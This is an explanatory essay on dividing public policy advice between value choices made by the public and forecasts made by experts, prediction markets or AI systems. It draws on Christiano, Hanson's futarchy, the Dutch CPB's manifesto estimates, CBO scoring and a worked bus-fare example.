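# Separating value choices from AI-generated predictions in public policy advice

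## What separating values from predictions means

Advice on public policy mixes predictions about what a policy would do with judgements about which results are worth having. Several proposals for better government separate the two. The public decides what it wants, directly or through its representatives, and forecasters estimate how far each policy would deliver it. The forecasters may be civil servants, academic experts, people betting their own money or, increasingly, AI systems. The worry behind these proposals goes back to Plato, who thought that democracy could not accommodate a division of labour in political decisions and counted this against it, as the philosopher Thomas Christiano recounts in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015).

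### A choice between two bus policies

An invented example shows where the line falls. A city has money for one of two bus policies, which cost the same. It can abolish fares, or it can keep them and add routes. The city's forecasters expect the following results each year:

| Policy | Savings for low-income households | Car trips removed |
|---|---|---|
| Free fares | $12 million | 2 million |
| More routes | $4 million | 6 million |

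All four numbers are forecasts that could turn out wrong, and the city could check them after a year or two. But even if all four are right, they don't settle the choice, because free fares help poor households more and more routes would reduce traffic more. To choose, the city needs to decide how much help for poor households is worth a given reduction in traffic.

Suppose its residents think that removing one car trip is worth *v* dollars of savings for low-income households. Free fares are then worth 12 + 2*v* million dollars, and more routes 4 + 6*v* million. The two are equal when *v* is $2. Free fares are ahead by 14 to 10 at $1 a trip, and more routes are ahead by 22 to 18 at $3. No forecast or study of bus passengers can establish whether the right figure is $1 or $3, because setting it is a value choice, meaning a decision about which outcomes matter and how much. Putting these two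 columns in the table, and leaving out crowding on the buses and the time that existing passengers would save, was also a value choice.

The forecasts can still change the decision. Suppose better evidence cuts the estimate for new routes from 6 million trips to 4 million. The break-even rate rises from $2 to $4, and a resident who put the figure at $3 should now switch to free fares, even though her values haven't changed. Two neighbours who argue over the buses may disagree about how much poverty and traffic matter, or they may agree about both and disagree only about what new routes would do. Evidence could settle the second disagreement but probably not the first, and it is hard to tell them apart in an ordinary council debate.

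### The case for dividing the work

The usual argument is that voters have authority over ends but little reason to study means. Christiano (2019), who has worked out the democratic version in most detail, writes in *Democracy, Participation, and Information* that citizens should be "the choosers of the aims of society", while the rest of the state works out how to achieve those aims. Choosing aims includes choosing the trade-offs between them, and citizens must make these definite enough to guide policy. In the bus city, "help the poor and cut traffic" would be too vague, and residents would have to give officials something close to a figure for *v*.

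Christiano would leave the choice of aims to everybody because society recognises no experts on the subject. He allows that some people think better than others about what a society should pursue, but in a society with many moral outlooks nobody can identify them in a way that the rest would accept. Giving a chosen few more official power would therefore favour some people's interests over others'. Expertise about means does exist, and ordinary people could acquire it only by neglecting their jobs and families.

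Voters would also gain little by studying policy. One vote almost never changes the result of a large election, so a resident who spends a month on transport economics cannot expect better buses in return. This idea, known as rational ignorance, goes back to the economist Anthony Downs, and sceptics about democracy rely heavily on it. Christiano rejects their crude version of it. If it were true, educated people would bother with politics least, because they should understand the logic best, yet they know the most about politics. Many voters also care about the common good and want to do their fair share. And people manage well enough with doctors and mechanics whose work they do not understand. His case for dividing the work therefore rests on voters being busy and specialists holding most of the relevant knowledge, not on voters being selfish or foolish.

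The economist Robin Hanson draws a similar division in criticising democratic institutions. Every decision combines values with information, he argues in Clearer Thinking's *Systems of governance built on prediction markets* (2023), a podcast interview, and democracy does "a pretty bad job" of gathering the information. He would change how information is gathered and leave the voting on values roughly as it is. His evidence is in an earlier paper, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2007). Only 29 per cent of American adults could name their member of Congress, according to research he cites, and policy on tariffs and immigration is often closer to public opinion than to the advice of relevant experts. He concedes that voters' ignorance need not do serious harm in theory, because random mistakes cancel out in a large electorate and voters could remove a government whenever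 their own lives went worse than expected. But real voters seem to vote for what they believe is good for the country rather than for themselves, so it matters whether they understand a policy's effects on the country.

Hanson would have betting markets do the estimating, under a form of government he calls futarchy. He opposes handing power to experts, warning in *Futarchy* that they might serve their own interests and would soon stop being the people who know most. Christiano leaves the estimating to legislators, parties and experts, with citizens watching over them.

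The weak point is whether citizens can do that watching. A yacht owner who cannot sail can still tell whether the captain has reached Bermuda or Haiti, but the political philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Values-Only Voting?* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2017) that voters often cannot tell whether a government has served their goals. If they elect a Full Employment Party and unemployment has doubled four years later, the party may have failed, or there may have been a terrible slump in which any other policy would have left even more people out of work. To tell which, voters would need the social science that the arrangement was meant to spare them. Brennan also doubts that voters are much better at judging values, because the biases that distort their beliefs about facts also distort their moral judgements.

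Christiano once thought it was enough for officials to actually pursue the citizens' aims. He now accepts that citizens also need reasonable confidence that officials are doing so. He thinks citizens can get this confidence with little effort, because rival parties and experts have strong incentives to speak up when a government relies on seriously deficient science. Brennan replies that voters who could tell good experts from bad would hardly have needed the arrangement.

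Public records of past forecasts can partly resolve this dispute. A resident who can't evaluate a transport model can still check whether the modeller's last fifty predictions came true. But the record only covers policies that governments adopted, so nobody can see how the Full Employment Party's rivals would have done.

### The basic terms

A *goal measure* is the number, or set of numbers, that the public chooses in advance for judging a policy's results. If the bus city's residents settle on $3 a trip, their goal measure could be yearly savings for low-income households plus $3 for every car trip removed. For a country, Hanson suggests starting with gross domestic product (GDP), the standard total of economic activity, and having elected representatives improve on it with measures of things such as health, leisure and inequality.

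A *conditional forecast* is a prediction of what will happen if the government adopts a certain policy, such as "if the city adds routes, people will make 6 million fewer car trips". A *causal effect* is the difference between the outcome with the policy and the outcome without it. Suppose the city adds its routes and car trips fall by 6 million, but rising fuel prices would have reduced them by 1 million anyway. The conditional forecast was right, but the causal effect of the routes was a reduction of 5 million trips, which is the figure the city needed when deciding whether to add them.

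A *performative prediction* is one whose announcement or use changes the outcome it is about. It can be self-fulfilling. If planners predict that a new bus route will run nearly empty, the company may put on only one bus an hour, and the poor service will keep passengers away. A prediction can also be self-defeating, as when a warning that the eight o'clock bus will be packed sends enough people to the 8.20 to leave seats free on the earlier bus. The economist and journalist Tim Harford, in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), observes that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and is uneasy about highly accurate ones coming from systems that the world's most powerful companies control.

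A *scoring rule* is a way of marking forecasts once the outcome is known. The most common is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80 per cent chance that the new routes will open on time scores 0.04 if they do and 0.64 if they do not.

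The Brier score is also a *proper* scoring rule, which means forecasters do best by reporting what they believe, provided the report does not affect the outcome. A forecaster who believes the probability is 80 per cent and reports it can expect an average score of 0.16. If she exaggerates to 100 per cent or hedges at 60, her expected score worsens to 0.20. Published tables often use a scale on which higher is better. On the scale Harford describes, a forecaster who is always certain and always right gets 100, and one who answers 50-50 to everything gets 50.

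*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred road projects a 70 per cent chance of finishing on time, about seventy should do so. Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. In a city where half of all projects run late, someone who gives every project a 50 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone tell which projects are likely to run late.

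A *prediction market* is a market in contracts that pay out if an event happens, so their prices can be read as probabilities. If a contract that pays $1 if the routes open by June trades at 60 cents, the price implies a chance of roughly 60 per cent. A trader with good reason to think the chance is 75 per cent can buy, expecting to make 15 cents on each contract, and her buying pushes the price up. Traders therefore have a motive to reveal what they know. A *decision market* applies this to choices by running a conditional market for each option and cancelling the bets on options that are not chosen. In Hanson's standard example, a company's board compares the prices in two markets for its shares, one valid only if the chief executive leaves and the other only if the chief executive stays.

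### Why the question has become practical

Until recently, good forecasts were too expensive to commission for every decision a council makes. The best human source was *superforecasters*, people with long records of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. The blogger Scott Alexander notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that a team of them would charge thousands of dollars and take weeks. When he asked an AI forecaster about the future of the common cold for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the answer took five minutes and cost $8. The best such systems now roughly match superforecasters on standard forecasting questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, but AI has had more trouble with conditional questions, the kind that policy decisions depend on. At this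 price and speed, a city could ask about both bus policies, and about twenty variants of each, in a morning.

### Four difficulties

Cheap forecasts leave four difficulties standing, and any plan for dividing the work has to deal with them.

Goals are hard to measure. Car trips are easy to count, but residents may have wanted quieter streets and cleaner air, and the number of car trips could fall while lorries made the streets noisier and the air dirtier. The forecasters have no reason to look at anything the formula omits.

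A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. The planners' forecast for the nearly empty route was correct only because the bus company acted on it. A more optimistic forecast might have led the company to run frequent buses and attract plenty of passengers, and would have looked just as accurate.

Forecasters may gain by misreporting. A proper scoring rule protects against this only if they care about nothing but their score. A consultant who hopes to win the contract for the new routes may accept a bad score if an inflated forecast persuades the city to build them.

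Forecasts also contain value judgements. Before anyone can estimate savings for low-income households, somebody has to decide which households count as low-income and how many years of savings to include. Brennan doubts how far anyone can separate values from forecasts, because residents can hardly put a sensible price on a car trip until they know what removing one would cost them.

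## Arrangements for dividing the work between public and forecaster

Any arrangement must specify who sets the goal, who forecasts and who decides. The arrangements below differ most in how far the forecast binds the decision. Dutch voters can ignore their official forecasters, whereas under full futarchy a gap between two market prices would turn a proposal into law.

### Official forecasts of Dutch party manifestos

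The oldest working arrangement is the official forecasting office, such as the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB, its Dutch initials), which dates from 1945. Before each general election since 1986, its economists have estimated how the parties' programmes would affect the economy and the public finances. Parties choose whether to take part. In 2023, 26 parties stood, but CPB invited only those that had won seats at the previous election (CPB 2023).

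The economists work from a list of concrete measures that each party sends them, not from the published manifesto, so a party that promises better schools has to say how much it would spend and how. CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2027-2030* (2025), the report on the latest exercise, sets out the rules. The office leaves out measures worth less than €200 million, with some exceptions for climate and nitrogen rules. It also leaves out anything the national government could not do by itself. It caps unspecified savings on civil servants and subsidies because the analysis would not show the consequences of such cuts.

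The economists then compare each package with a *baseline*, their projection of what will happen if policy stays as it is. They estimate what each measure would do to the budget and run the whole package through a set of models, including Saffier, which covers growth, wages and prices, and Mimosi, which covers household purchasing power. The models are based on past data and work best for small changes to current policy, so the economists use their judgement to adjust the results for larger changes. Sometimes they can give only a rough estimate. For instance, they could not predict the effect of any single asylum restriction, so they assumed that a party's restrictions together would reduce applications by 5 or 10 per cent, depending on their number and strictness.

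The choice of baseline affects whether a plan looks like a cut or an increase. Dutch health spending would grow by €16.1 billion over the next government's term without new policies, and by €8.7 billion under the plans of D66, a progressive liberal party. That is a saving of €7.4 billion against the baseline, and news coverage called such savings cuts. *How do Dutch political parties aim to boost spending on defence?* (DutchNews, 2025) reported that almost all the parties planned to cut health care to help pay for other spending. Yet health spending would rise under all ten programmes. CPB publishes the figures both ways, so readers can see the total change and each party's contribution to it.

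### What the 2025 exercise did

Ten parties took part before the election of October 2025. Without new policies, yearly public spending would rise by €30 billion between 2026 and 2030. The centre-right VVD would limit the rise to €21 billion. The pro-European party Volt would increase it to €77 billion, partly by replacing tax credits with a household allowance. Three parties proposed to replace most benefits and tax credits, and the economists found that all three plans would simplify the system but weaken the incentive to work and eventually reduce the number of hours worked.

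The estimates for poverty drew the most attention. Under the VVD's programme, which would freeze social security benefits for two years, the share of people in poverty would rise from 2.8 per cent to 3.5 per cent by 2030. The party's MP Eric van der Burg accepted the estimate and replied that the VVD was "making different choices", as DutchNews (2025) reported. Frans Timmermans, who led the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, attacked the programme on television for pushing more than 150,000 people into poverty, and said his own would lift 170,000 out. The division worked much as its supporters hope, because both parties accepted the same estimates and argued about whether the VVD's other aims justified the extra poverty.

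But Geert Wilders's PVV, which was leading in the polls, declined to take part in the exercise, as did the Socialist Party and Forum for Democracy. Voters therefore had no comparable figures for the most popular party in the country. Jaspers (2025), who recorded Timmermans's outburst, also complained in *Politieke partijen zwelgen in de schijnwerkelijkheid van het Centraal Planbureau* that the report ran to more than three hundred pages and that no normal person could find a way through it.

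The politicians were also claiming more than the economists had. CPB assumes that every measure can start within the next term of government, although the tax office and benefit agencies would need many years for some of them. It does this so that voters can see what each party intends, and it warns that the results are not forecasts. Once a government forms, CPB applies stricter standards and tries to allow for realistic starting dates. D66, the VVD and the Christian Democrats later wrote a coalition agreement. CPB and its environmental counterpart, PBL, estimated in *Analyse coalitieakkoord 2026-2030* (2026) that the agreement would bring more employment in the long run, but less secure incomes and possibly more reliance on informal care. Somebody could check those estimates in a few years.

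In this arrangement, the parties and voters set the goals, and the voters decide. The economists still have some say over values, because they choose which results to report. For the 2025 edition, they gave more weight to the long term than before and showed nine results in charts as arrows pointing up or down.

### How parties shape their plans, and whether the estimates are right

In a confidential process, each party sees provisional results and may revise its plans twice, first after learning how the measures would affect the budget and again after seeing the full economic effects. CPB considers this chance to revise one of the main benefits of the exercise, because parties can drop or redesign measures that turn out to have unintended side effects.

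The same process lets a party learn which policies score well in the model. In *De rekenmodellen van het Centraal Planbureau houden vooral rekening met links* (2023), the economist Eduard Bomhoff claims that Kees Vendrik, a former MP for the green party GroenLinks, worked out long ago that a party could improve its results by raising domestic public spending for a few years, but not for so long that government debt spoiled them. Bomhoff is a hostile source, and outsiders cannot test his claim because the drafts are secret. The published results do not show whether a revision would improve life in the Netherlands or only the figures in the model. An AI forecaster that answered in minutes would let a party try hundreds of versions instead of two.

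The CPB also has no accuracy record for its manifesto estimates. No party governs alone on the programme it submitted, so the estimates can't be compared with outcomes. One study, *Evaluation of Dutch election programs*, ran a version of the CPB's model many times for five programmes, varying the uncertain numbers in it. The results changed surprisingly little, though the study advised caution where two parties came out close together. This is some reassurance about the model's exact settings but none about whether the model itself is right, since every run used the same equations. Schinkel (2022), explaining why the left-wing party BIJ1 refuses to take part, objects to the models themselves, calling them ideological and saying they make a change of economic system unthinkable. In *Keuzes in Kaart 2025-2028* (2023), the CPB tells readers to trust the direction and relative size of the differences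 between parties more than the exact results.

The stronger argument for the exercise is that it discourages unrealistic promises. According to Bolhuis, in an article for the Montesquieu Institute, researchers agree that parties make fewer of them when a neutral expert assesses their programmes and the media can see the results. The estimates do not have to be very accurate for this to work, because a party has to say where the money will come from before anybody runs a model. Ireland, England, Australia and Belgium have started more limited versions of the exercise.

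### How the US Congressional Budget Office scores bills

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates the budget effects of individual bills. It has about 270 employees. Each year they produce nearly 700 formal cost estimates for bills that set up or change programmes, another 100 for spending bills, and thousands of informal estimates, according to the National Taxpayers Union (2024), a group that campaigns for lower taxes. A formal estimate, or *score*, is the change a bill would make to spending and revenue compared with a baseline that assumes current law continues. If a programme costs $100 billion a year in the baseline and the CBO expects it to cost $108 billion a year under the bill, the score is $8 billion a year.

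Congress sets the goals and decides, but the CBO's figures have more force than the CPB's because Congress uses them to enforce its own budget rules. They are also narrower, since a score gives the cost of a health bill but not the number of healthy years it would add. Members therefore have to weigh a precise cost against benefits that nobody has estimated in the same way.

The office publishes a yearly check on its budget projections. On average, its forecasts for a year that starts within a few months have missed revenue by 6 per cent, spending by 3 per cent, and the deficit by 1.1 per cent of GDP, according to CBO (2026). At the economy's size in 2025, 1.1 per cent is about $330 billion. The deficit error in the forecast for 2024 was also 1.1 per cent of GDP, according to CBO (2025). The error for 2025 was 0.7 per cent.

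Part of the 2025 error came from tariffs. The CBO had projected $76 billion in customs duties, but the government collected $195 billion after raising tariff rates. The CBO had not tried to predict the rate increases, because its baseline is a conditional forecast that assumes the administration's policies stay the same. Without customs duties, the error in the deficit falls to 0.3 per cent of GDP.

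This record mixes errors in the scores with other errors, so it doesn't show how accurate the scores are on their own. Before checking a projection, CBO adds its own estimates of the effects of laws passed since the projection was made. A bad score adds to the total error, but so does an unexpected boom in share prices. Suppose the programme in the earlier example ends up costing $112 billion. The office may have misjudged the bill, or perhaps the programme would have cost $104 billion without it. We can't tell which from the accounts, because a score estimates how much the bill changes spending, and the accounts only record spending with the bill in force.

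Members of Congress, like Dutch parties, adjust their bills in response to the estimates. The National Taxpayers Union notes that they often ask for informal estimates while drafting and address unexpected costs before the official estimate comes out.

### AI scenarios for voters

Scott Alexander has proposed a broader arrangement for individual voters, in which the voter sets the goal, the AI forecasts, and the electorate decides. His July 2026 post on AI forecasters for Astral Codex Ten considers what an AI should do when somebody asks how to vote in the next presidential election. He thinks it should describe what the world might look like under JD Vance and under Gavin Newsom, then discuss with the voter which would be better, without naming a candidate itself. If one world had a recession and the other a boom, that might settle the matter.

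Alexander argues that chatbots have least to offer on the questions where better thinking might matter most, because their makers have mostly trained them to stay out of political controversies. If they gave opinions instead, these might be the opinions of the company that built them or of the government that regulates it. Forecasting offers a way around this problem, because test questions can show which method of answering predicts best, regardless of who built it. The AI can then be frank about a policy's consequences without telling anyone what to value.

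Such an adviser would also avoid some of the CPB's problems. It could assess a party's plans without the party's permission, and it could take into account that a candidate was unlikely to keep some promises. A voter who cared mostly about rents or the risk of war could ask about those.

AI forecasters have earned their scores on questions such as who will win an election or whether two countries will go to war within a year. Alexander admits that much less is known about how they handle slow changes to a whole society, which the proposal needs them to predict because a description of a four-year presidency would be full of such changes. This uncertainty also gives people a reason to dismiss forecasts they dislike. Alexander asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, which his own movement is working for. They put the chance at 1 per cent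 and 2.2 per cent, and he decided that the question was probably outside the range of things they were good at. A voter who hears that her candidate will bring a recession could dismiss that forecast on the same grounds.

Two AIs might also disagree about the same candidate because of a biased company, a government that imposes its own views, or accidents of training. Alexander would have them bet against each other in a prediction market and rely on the market price. The market would not settle what to include in a description of a candidate's presidency. No description can cover everything, and an AI influences the choice of candidate if it describes the recession first and the courts later.

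### Markets that advise or veto

Hanson thinks his objection to putting experts in charge also applies to official advisers. Nobody holds an official post in a betting market. Hanson argues that people who know they lack expertise stay out, and those who wrongly think they have it lose money and leave.

The mildest use of such markets is to advise legislators. The legislature adopts a measure of national welfare, and a decision market estimates its future value with and without a bill. Legislators see the two prices and vote as they please. They might well ignore the prices, as they ignore experts. Advisory prices can also mislead when the people deciding know more than the traders, a problem Hanson calls decision selection bias in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*.

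Hanson's intermediate proposal gives the markets a veto. Legislators still write and pass bills, but a bill fails if the market price of welfare with the bill is clearly below the price without it. Because traders can only block bills, a mistaken or manipulated price can do less harm, although it can still keep a bad law in place.

Under this rule, a bill is vetoed only if traders expect it to make welfare clearly worse. Suppose welfare is measured from 0 to 1, and traders expect 0.60 if the law stays as it is and 0.59 if the bill passes. That gap is too small to count as clear, so the bill survives the veto. Full futarchy requires a clearly higher price for a bill to pass, so the same bill would fail, and so would one at 0.61. Most bills would probably have only a small expected effect on a national measure, so for most of them a veto would leave the decision to the legislature, while futarchy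 would leave the law unchanged.

A single agency could also base its decisions on market prices. Hanson's example is a central bank, because people largely agree on what they want from one (growth, low unemployment and stable prices) and argue mostly about how to get it. The government would write these aims into a formula covering the next forty quarters. Each week traders would bet on the formula's result in three markets, one each for raising interest rates, lowering them and leaving them alone. If the price for raising or lowering stayed above the price for no change all week, the bank would have to make that change. Few other policy areas have such widely shared goals.

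### Full futarchy, step by step

Full futarchy applies the same method to all legislation. Elected representatives define national welfare and supervise the agencies that measure it, but they no longer choose policies. A national constitution contains the rule by which market prices determine which proposals become law.

The process starts with a proposal, which must state how to comply with it, which older policies it replaces, and the short period in which the markets can approve it. It may not violate constitutional rights. It also may not substantially change how the agencies define or measure welfare, because traders would otherwise approve a law that merely improved the statistics. Proposers pay a fee to discourage frivolous ideas. In Hanson's illustrative figures, the fee is $100,000, and a proposer whose policy succeeds receives ten times that amount.

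Trading then opens in *called-off bets*, which the exchange cancels if their condition does not come about. Suppose the proposal is a tariff cut, and welfare again runs from 0 to 1. A welfare contract pays $1 multiplied by the final figure, so it pays 66 cents if welfare turns out to be 0.66. In the market that counts only if the tariff cut becomes law, the contract trades at 62 cents. A trader who thinks the cut would bring welfare to 0.66 buys 1,000 contracts for $620. Her bet can end in several ways:

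| What happens | She receives | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| The tariff cut does not become law | $620 back | $0 |
| It becomes law and welfare is 0.66 | $660 | $40 gain |
| It becomes law and welfare is 0.55 | $550 | $70 loss |

Because she gets her money back if the cut fails, she does not need to guess whether it will pass. If *p* is the chance that it becomes law, her expected profit is *p* × ($660 − $620), which is positive for any *p* above zero. She should therefore buy whenever the price is below the welfare she expects with the cut. Other traders reason the same way, and the price settles near their combined estimate of welfare if the cut becomes law. Hanson writes this as E[W|N], the expected welfare *W* given the new policy *N*. The exchange cancels bets in the other market if the cut becomes law, so that market gives E[W|Q], the expected welfare under the status quo *Q*.

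Under this formula, traders earn little by backing proposals that are unlikely to become law. If the cut has an even chance of becoming law, the trader expects to make $20, but if its chance is 5 per cent, she expects to make only $2 and may not bother. Hanson concedes this, and suggests that people with unlikely proposals first try their ideas on a smaller scale. AI traders might also help, as Alexander expects that hundreds of them could bet on each question for very little money.

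Suppose the status quo price is 57 cents. The law then depends on whether 62 cents is clearly higher. Hanson's illustrative test uses the *bid-ask spread*, the gap between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. In each of two consecutive weeks, the difference between the two prices must be, on average, at least twice the spread in either market. If both spreads are 1 cent, the difference must be at least 2 cents, and here it is 5.

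The proposal can still fail in one more market, where traders bet on welfare as the legislature will define it a year later. It fails if they clearly expect the policy to lower welfare by that later definition. This protects against mistakes in the current definition. If it leaves out clean water, a trader who notices can bet that representatives will add it within the year. If the proposal passes this test, the tariff cut becomes law at once. The exchange cancels the status quo bets, and the rest pay out when the agencies publish their figures.

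A single stadium would not noticeably change a national measure, so Hanson would let the markets approve general rules under which smaller decisions use narrower goals, such as a region's welfare or a stadium's profits. These smaller systems could have lower fees and quicker tests.

Hanson's main argument is aimed at economists, who readily recommend policies that statistical studies link to higher GDP. He argues that traders can read the same studies and probably have a good reason if they disagree with one, so anyone who would act on the study should be willing to act on the price. This gives some support to advisory markets, but much less to a rule that turns the price into law. Rival experts can attack the reasoning in a study, and a legislature can weigh it against things the study left out, but a price comes with no reasoning to examine. Hanson mentions this as a small benefit for people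 who enjoy their illusions about politics. On Christiano's account, however, citizens trust officials partly because rivals speak up when the science is bad, and rivals would have little to attack in a price alone.

Hanson has a better answer to the complaint that futarchy would hand power to the rich. Wealthy people who bet without good information lose money to better-informed bettors, and the rules could limit how much money anyone brings to the market. He is modest about the proposal as a whole. He writes that an engineer would gladly work on an idea with a 5 per cent chance of success if success were worth thirty times the cost of trying. The expected return would then be one and a half times the cost, which would justify building a prototype before considering any change to a constitution.

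### Forecasting what people want

All these designs use forecasters to estimate the effects of policies and leave the values to the public. Some other designs use forecasters to predict what the public will want or approve of. The legal scholar Michael Abramowicz proposed "predictocracy" in a 2008 book, which Hanson discusses in *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy*. Markets would forecast whether people will later approve of a decision, and the government would act on the forecast. An AI version would predict each citizen's preferences and use the predictions in place of votes or surveys.

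These designs avoid what is probably futarchy's hardest task, combining everything a country cares about into one formula. But they treat approval as the test of a good decision. If a tariff makes people poorer and they blame a slump abroad, they may keep approving of the tariff, and traders who predicted their approval would be right. Under futarchy, traders who backed the same tariff would lose money, provided the welfare measure included incomes. Citizens would also lose the task Christiano reserves for them, choosing their own aims, because somebody else's estimate of those aims would replace their choice.

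The table sets the arrangements side by side, with predictocracy last because it divides the work differently.

| Arrangement | Who sets the goal | Who forecasts | Who decides | Main argument for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecasting office | Parties, legislators and voters, with no formula | Civil servants using models | Voters or the legislature | Gives rivals common figures and discourages unrealistic promises |
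| AI scenario advice | Each voter | An AI system | Voters | Is cheap and covers whatever the voter cares about |
| Advisory market | The legislature, with a formal measure | Traders | The legislature | Rewards people for what they know |
| Veto market | The legislature, with a formal measure | Traders | The legislature, unless prices clearly oppose the bill | A bad price can only block change |
| Full futarchy | The legislature, with a formal measure | Traders | Market prices, under a fixed rule | Politicians cannot ignore the forecast |
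| Predictocracy | Nobody in advance; later approval is the test | Traders | The government, acting on the forecast of approval | Needs no formula for welfare |

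## Setting a goal that forecasts can be scored against

Nobody can score a forecast of "better transport", because two people could look at the same buses in five years and disagree about whether they had improved. A city that wants to score its forecasters, or let traders bet on its policies, must first turn what residents care about into a goal measure. Most steps in that process involve value choices, including some that seem administrative.

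### From concerns to a number

Setting a goal starts with listing the outcomes people want. This is the easy part, because people agree on many outcomes until they have to give up some of one to get more of another. According to Nelson's *What Do We Want From AI?* (2026), the policy scholar Barry Bozeman surveyed more than 2,000 Americans and found that over 90 per cent supported freedom of speech, gender equality and physical safety. Over 80 per cent supported access to health care and privacy.

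Each outcome then needs an indicator that an agency can count. For the bus city's savings, the obvious indicator, the number of free rides low-income passengers take multiplied by the old fare, would overstate the savings of anyone who rides more once the bus is free. A passenger who used to take ten rides a week at $2 and now takes 25 would appear to save $50, though she was spending only $20. The extra rides are worth something to her, but presumably less than $2 each, or she would have paid for them before.

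The indicators need weights, which work as exchange rates between them, and the measure needs a time horizon. Suppose the bus city sets the weight at $3 a car trip, which makes free fares worth $18 million a year and new routes worth $22 million a year. The new routes take four years to start running. Free fares are therefore worth more over ten years ($180 million against $132 million), but new routes are worth more over thirty ($572 million against $540 million).

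The city may also apply a discount rate, a yearly percentage by which later benefits count for less. At 3 per cent, $1 million of benefits in thirty years counts as about $412,000 today. At that rate, free fares come out ahead again over thirty years, $353 million to $349 million. Economists can help set the rate by estimating how rich the city will be by then, but they can't tell residents how much to care about future bus riders.

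Hanson's simplest measure for a country averages the square root of GDP over all future years, discounted at a few per cent a year. Since traders can't wait for ever for their money, he suggests averaging over the next twenty years and adding a term for welfare as the government will define it when that period ends.

Finally, somebody has to decide who counts and how to combine different groups. One version takes the square root of each group's annual output separately, so an extra dollar counts for less as a group gets richer. If one group produces $100 billion a year and another produces $400 billion, the square roots, measured in billions, are 10 and 20. Raising the poorer group's figure to 11 takes an extra $21 billion, while raising the richer group's to 21 takes an extra $41 billion. Hanson would also let a country include foreigners and animals. His illustrative weights are 10 per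 cent for any person anywhere and 50 per cent for allies, possible children and likely migrants.

The way a goal combines outcomes for different people can change which policy comes out best. Yan, Dai and Nie (2025), in *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, used a computer model of Chicago's buses and traffic to compare 27 combinations of fare, sales tax and charge on drivers. The best combination for all travellers taken together was a 75-cent fare, a 1.5 per cent sales tax and a charge of 50 cents per car trip. The best combination for the worst-off traveller had the same fare and tax but a charge of $1 per car trip.

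### How exact the weights have to be

A city can often choose correctly without agreeing on a weight. In the bus example, new routes are the better choice if *v*, the value of removing one car trip, is above $2, and free fares are better if it is below. That threshold is the extra $8 million that free fares save low-income households, divided by the extra 4 million trips that new routes remove. Three residents who set *v* at $2.50, $5 and $10 should all vote for more routes, even though they disagree widely about the value of reducing traffic.

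If the forecast for free fares rises from 2 million trips to 4 million, adding routes leads by only 2 million trips, and the threshold rises to 8 ÷ 2, or $4. The resident who said $2.50 should now prefer free fares, so the three neighbours now disagree.

| Trips removed by free fares | Trips removed by more routes | More routes are better if a trip is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 6 million | $2.00 |
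| 2 million | 5 million | $2.67 |
| 4 million | 6 million | $4.00 |

If free fares removed 6 million trips, they would be at least as good as the new routes on both counts, so no positive weight could make the new routes score higher.

Transport forecasts are often wrong by enough to move the threshold. Yan and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which demand forecasts for about 85 per cent of rail projects and half of road projects were wrong by more than 20 per cent. A 20 per cent error separates the first two rows of the table. A council could therefore calculate the threshold across the full range of plausible forecasts and ask residents which side of it they are on. If nearly everyone is above $4, the council can stop arguing about the exact figure.

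### Who sets the weights

The council could put the question to a vote. To choose between two policies, it would only need to ask residents whether removing a car trip is worth more than $2. But residents who know which answer leads to which policy may pick the answer that gets them the buses they want. And if the forecast changes and the threshold becomes $4, the council can't tell from a majority for "more than $2" whether a majority would also vote for "more than $4".

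It would learn more by asking every resident for a figure and taking the middle one. If people always prefer figures closer to their own, no other figure can beat the middle one in a straight majority vote. With several weights to set, though, a majority may prefer some other combination to any that is chosen, so votes could cycle from one to the next. Hanson notes that such cycling seems to cause little trouble in today's democracies, but this may be partly because voters are ignorant, so a better-informed system could be less stable.

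He leaves the job to elected representatives, and suggests in an essay for the Cato Institute that they could add even artistic achievement to GDP. People would argue for or against a change by pointing to real or imaginary choices in which their preferred measure ranks the better option higher. In a variant that Peter McCluskey suggested to him, representatives draw up a large set of imaginary choices between national outcomes instead of writing a formula. A jury or the legislature later decides a random sample of these choices, and the official measure is whichever formula traders expect to match those decisions most often. This may suit people who can tell which of two situations they prefer but don't know what price to put on a car trip.

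Citizens' assemblies give people more time to work out what they think. A lottery picks a few dozen or a few hundred residents, who hear evidence and discuss it before making recommendations. Nelson prefers this kind of deliberation to polls, which record opinions at one moment while people are still learning about a subject. He thinks the positions people reach through discussion are less likely to change. However, residents outside the assembly have not heard the evidence and may not accept weights that only make sense to those who have.

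Participatory Value Evaluation reaches more people by running online. Participants choose among policies under a limited budget, as a government has to. They can't choose everything they want, so what they give up is evidence of how much weight they place on different outcomes.

### The energy survey in Súdwest-Fryslân

The Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân used this method in April and May 2020 to plan its energy policy, hoping to avoid the public resistance that earlier projects had met. The organisers drew up six options with help from 45 citizens, and 1,376 people then divided 100 points among them. On average, putting the municipality in charge received 29 points, leaving it to the inhabitants 22, and becoming a major energy supplier for the whole country 5. Of the participants, 876 also gave written reasons for at least one of their choices.

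The points show which policies people liked but not why. Someone may buy solar panels because she cares about the climate or because she wants a lower electricity bill, and the purchase doesn't show which. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) tried to infer each person's values from their points and written reasons. A team of four had already identified 18 values in the written reasons, and the researchers kept the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

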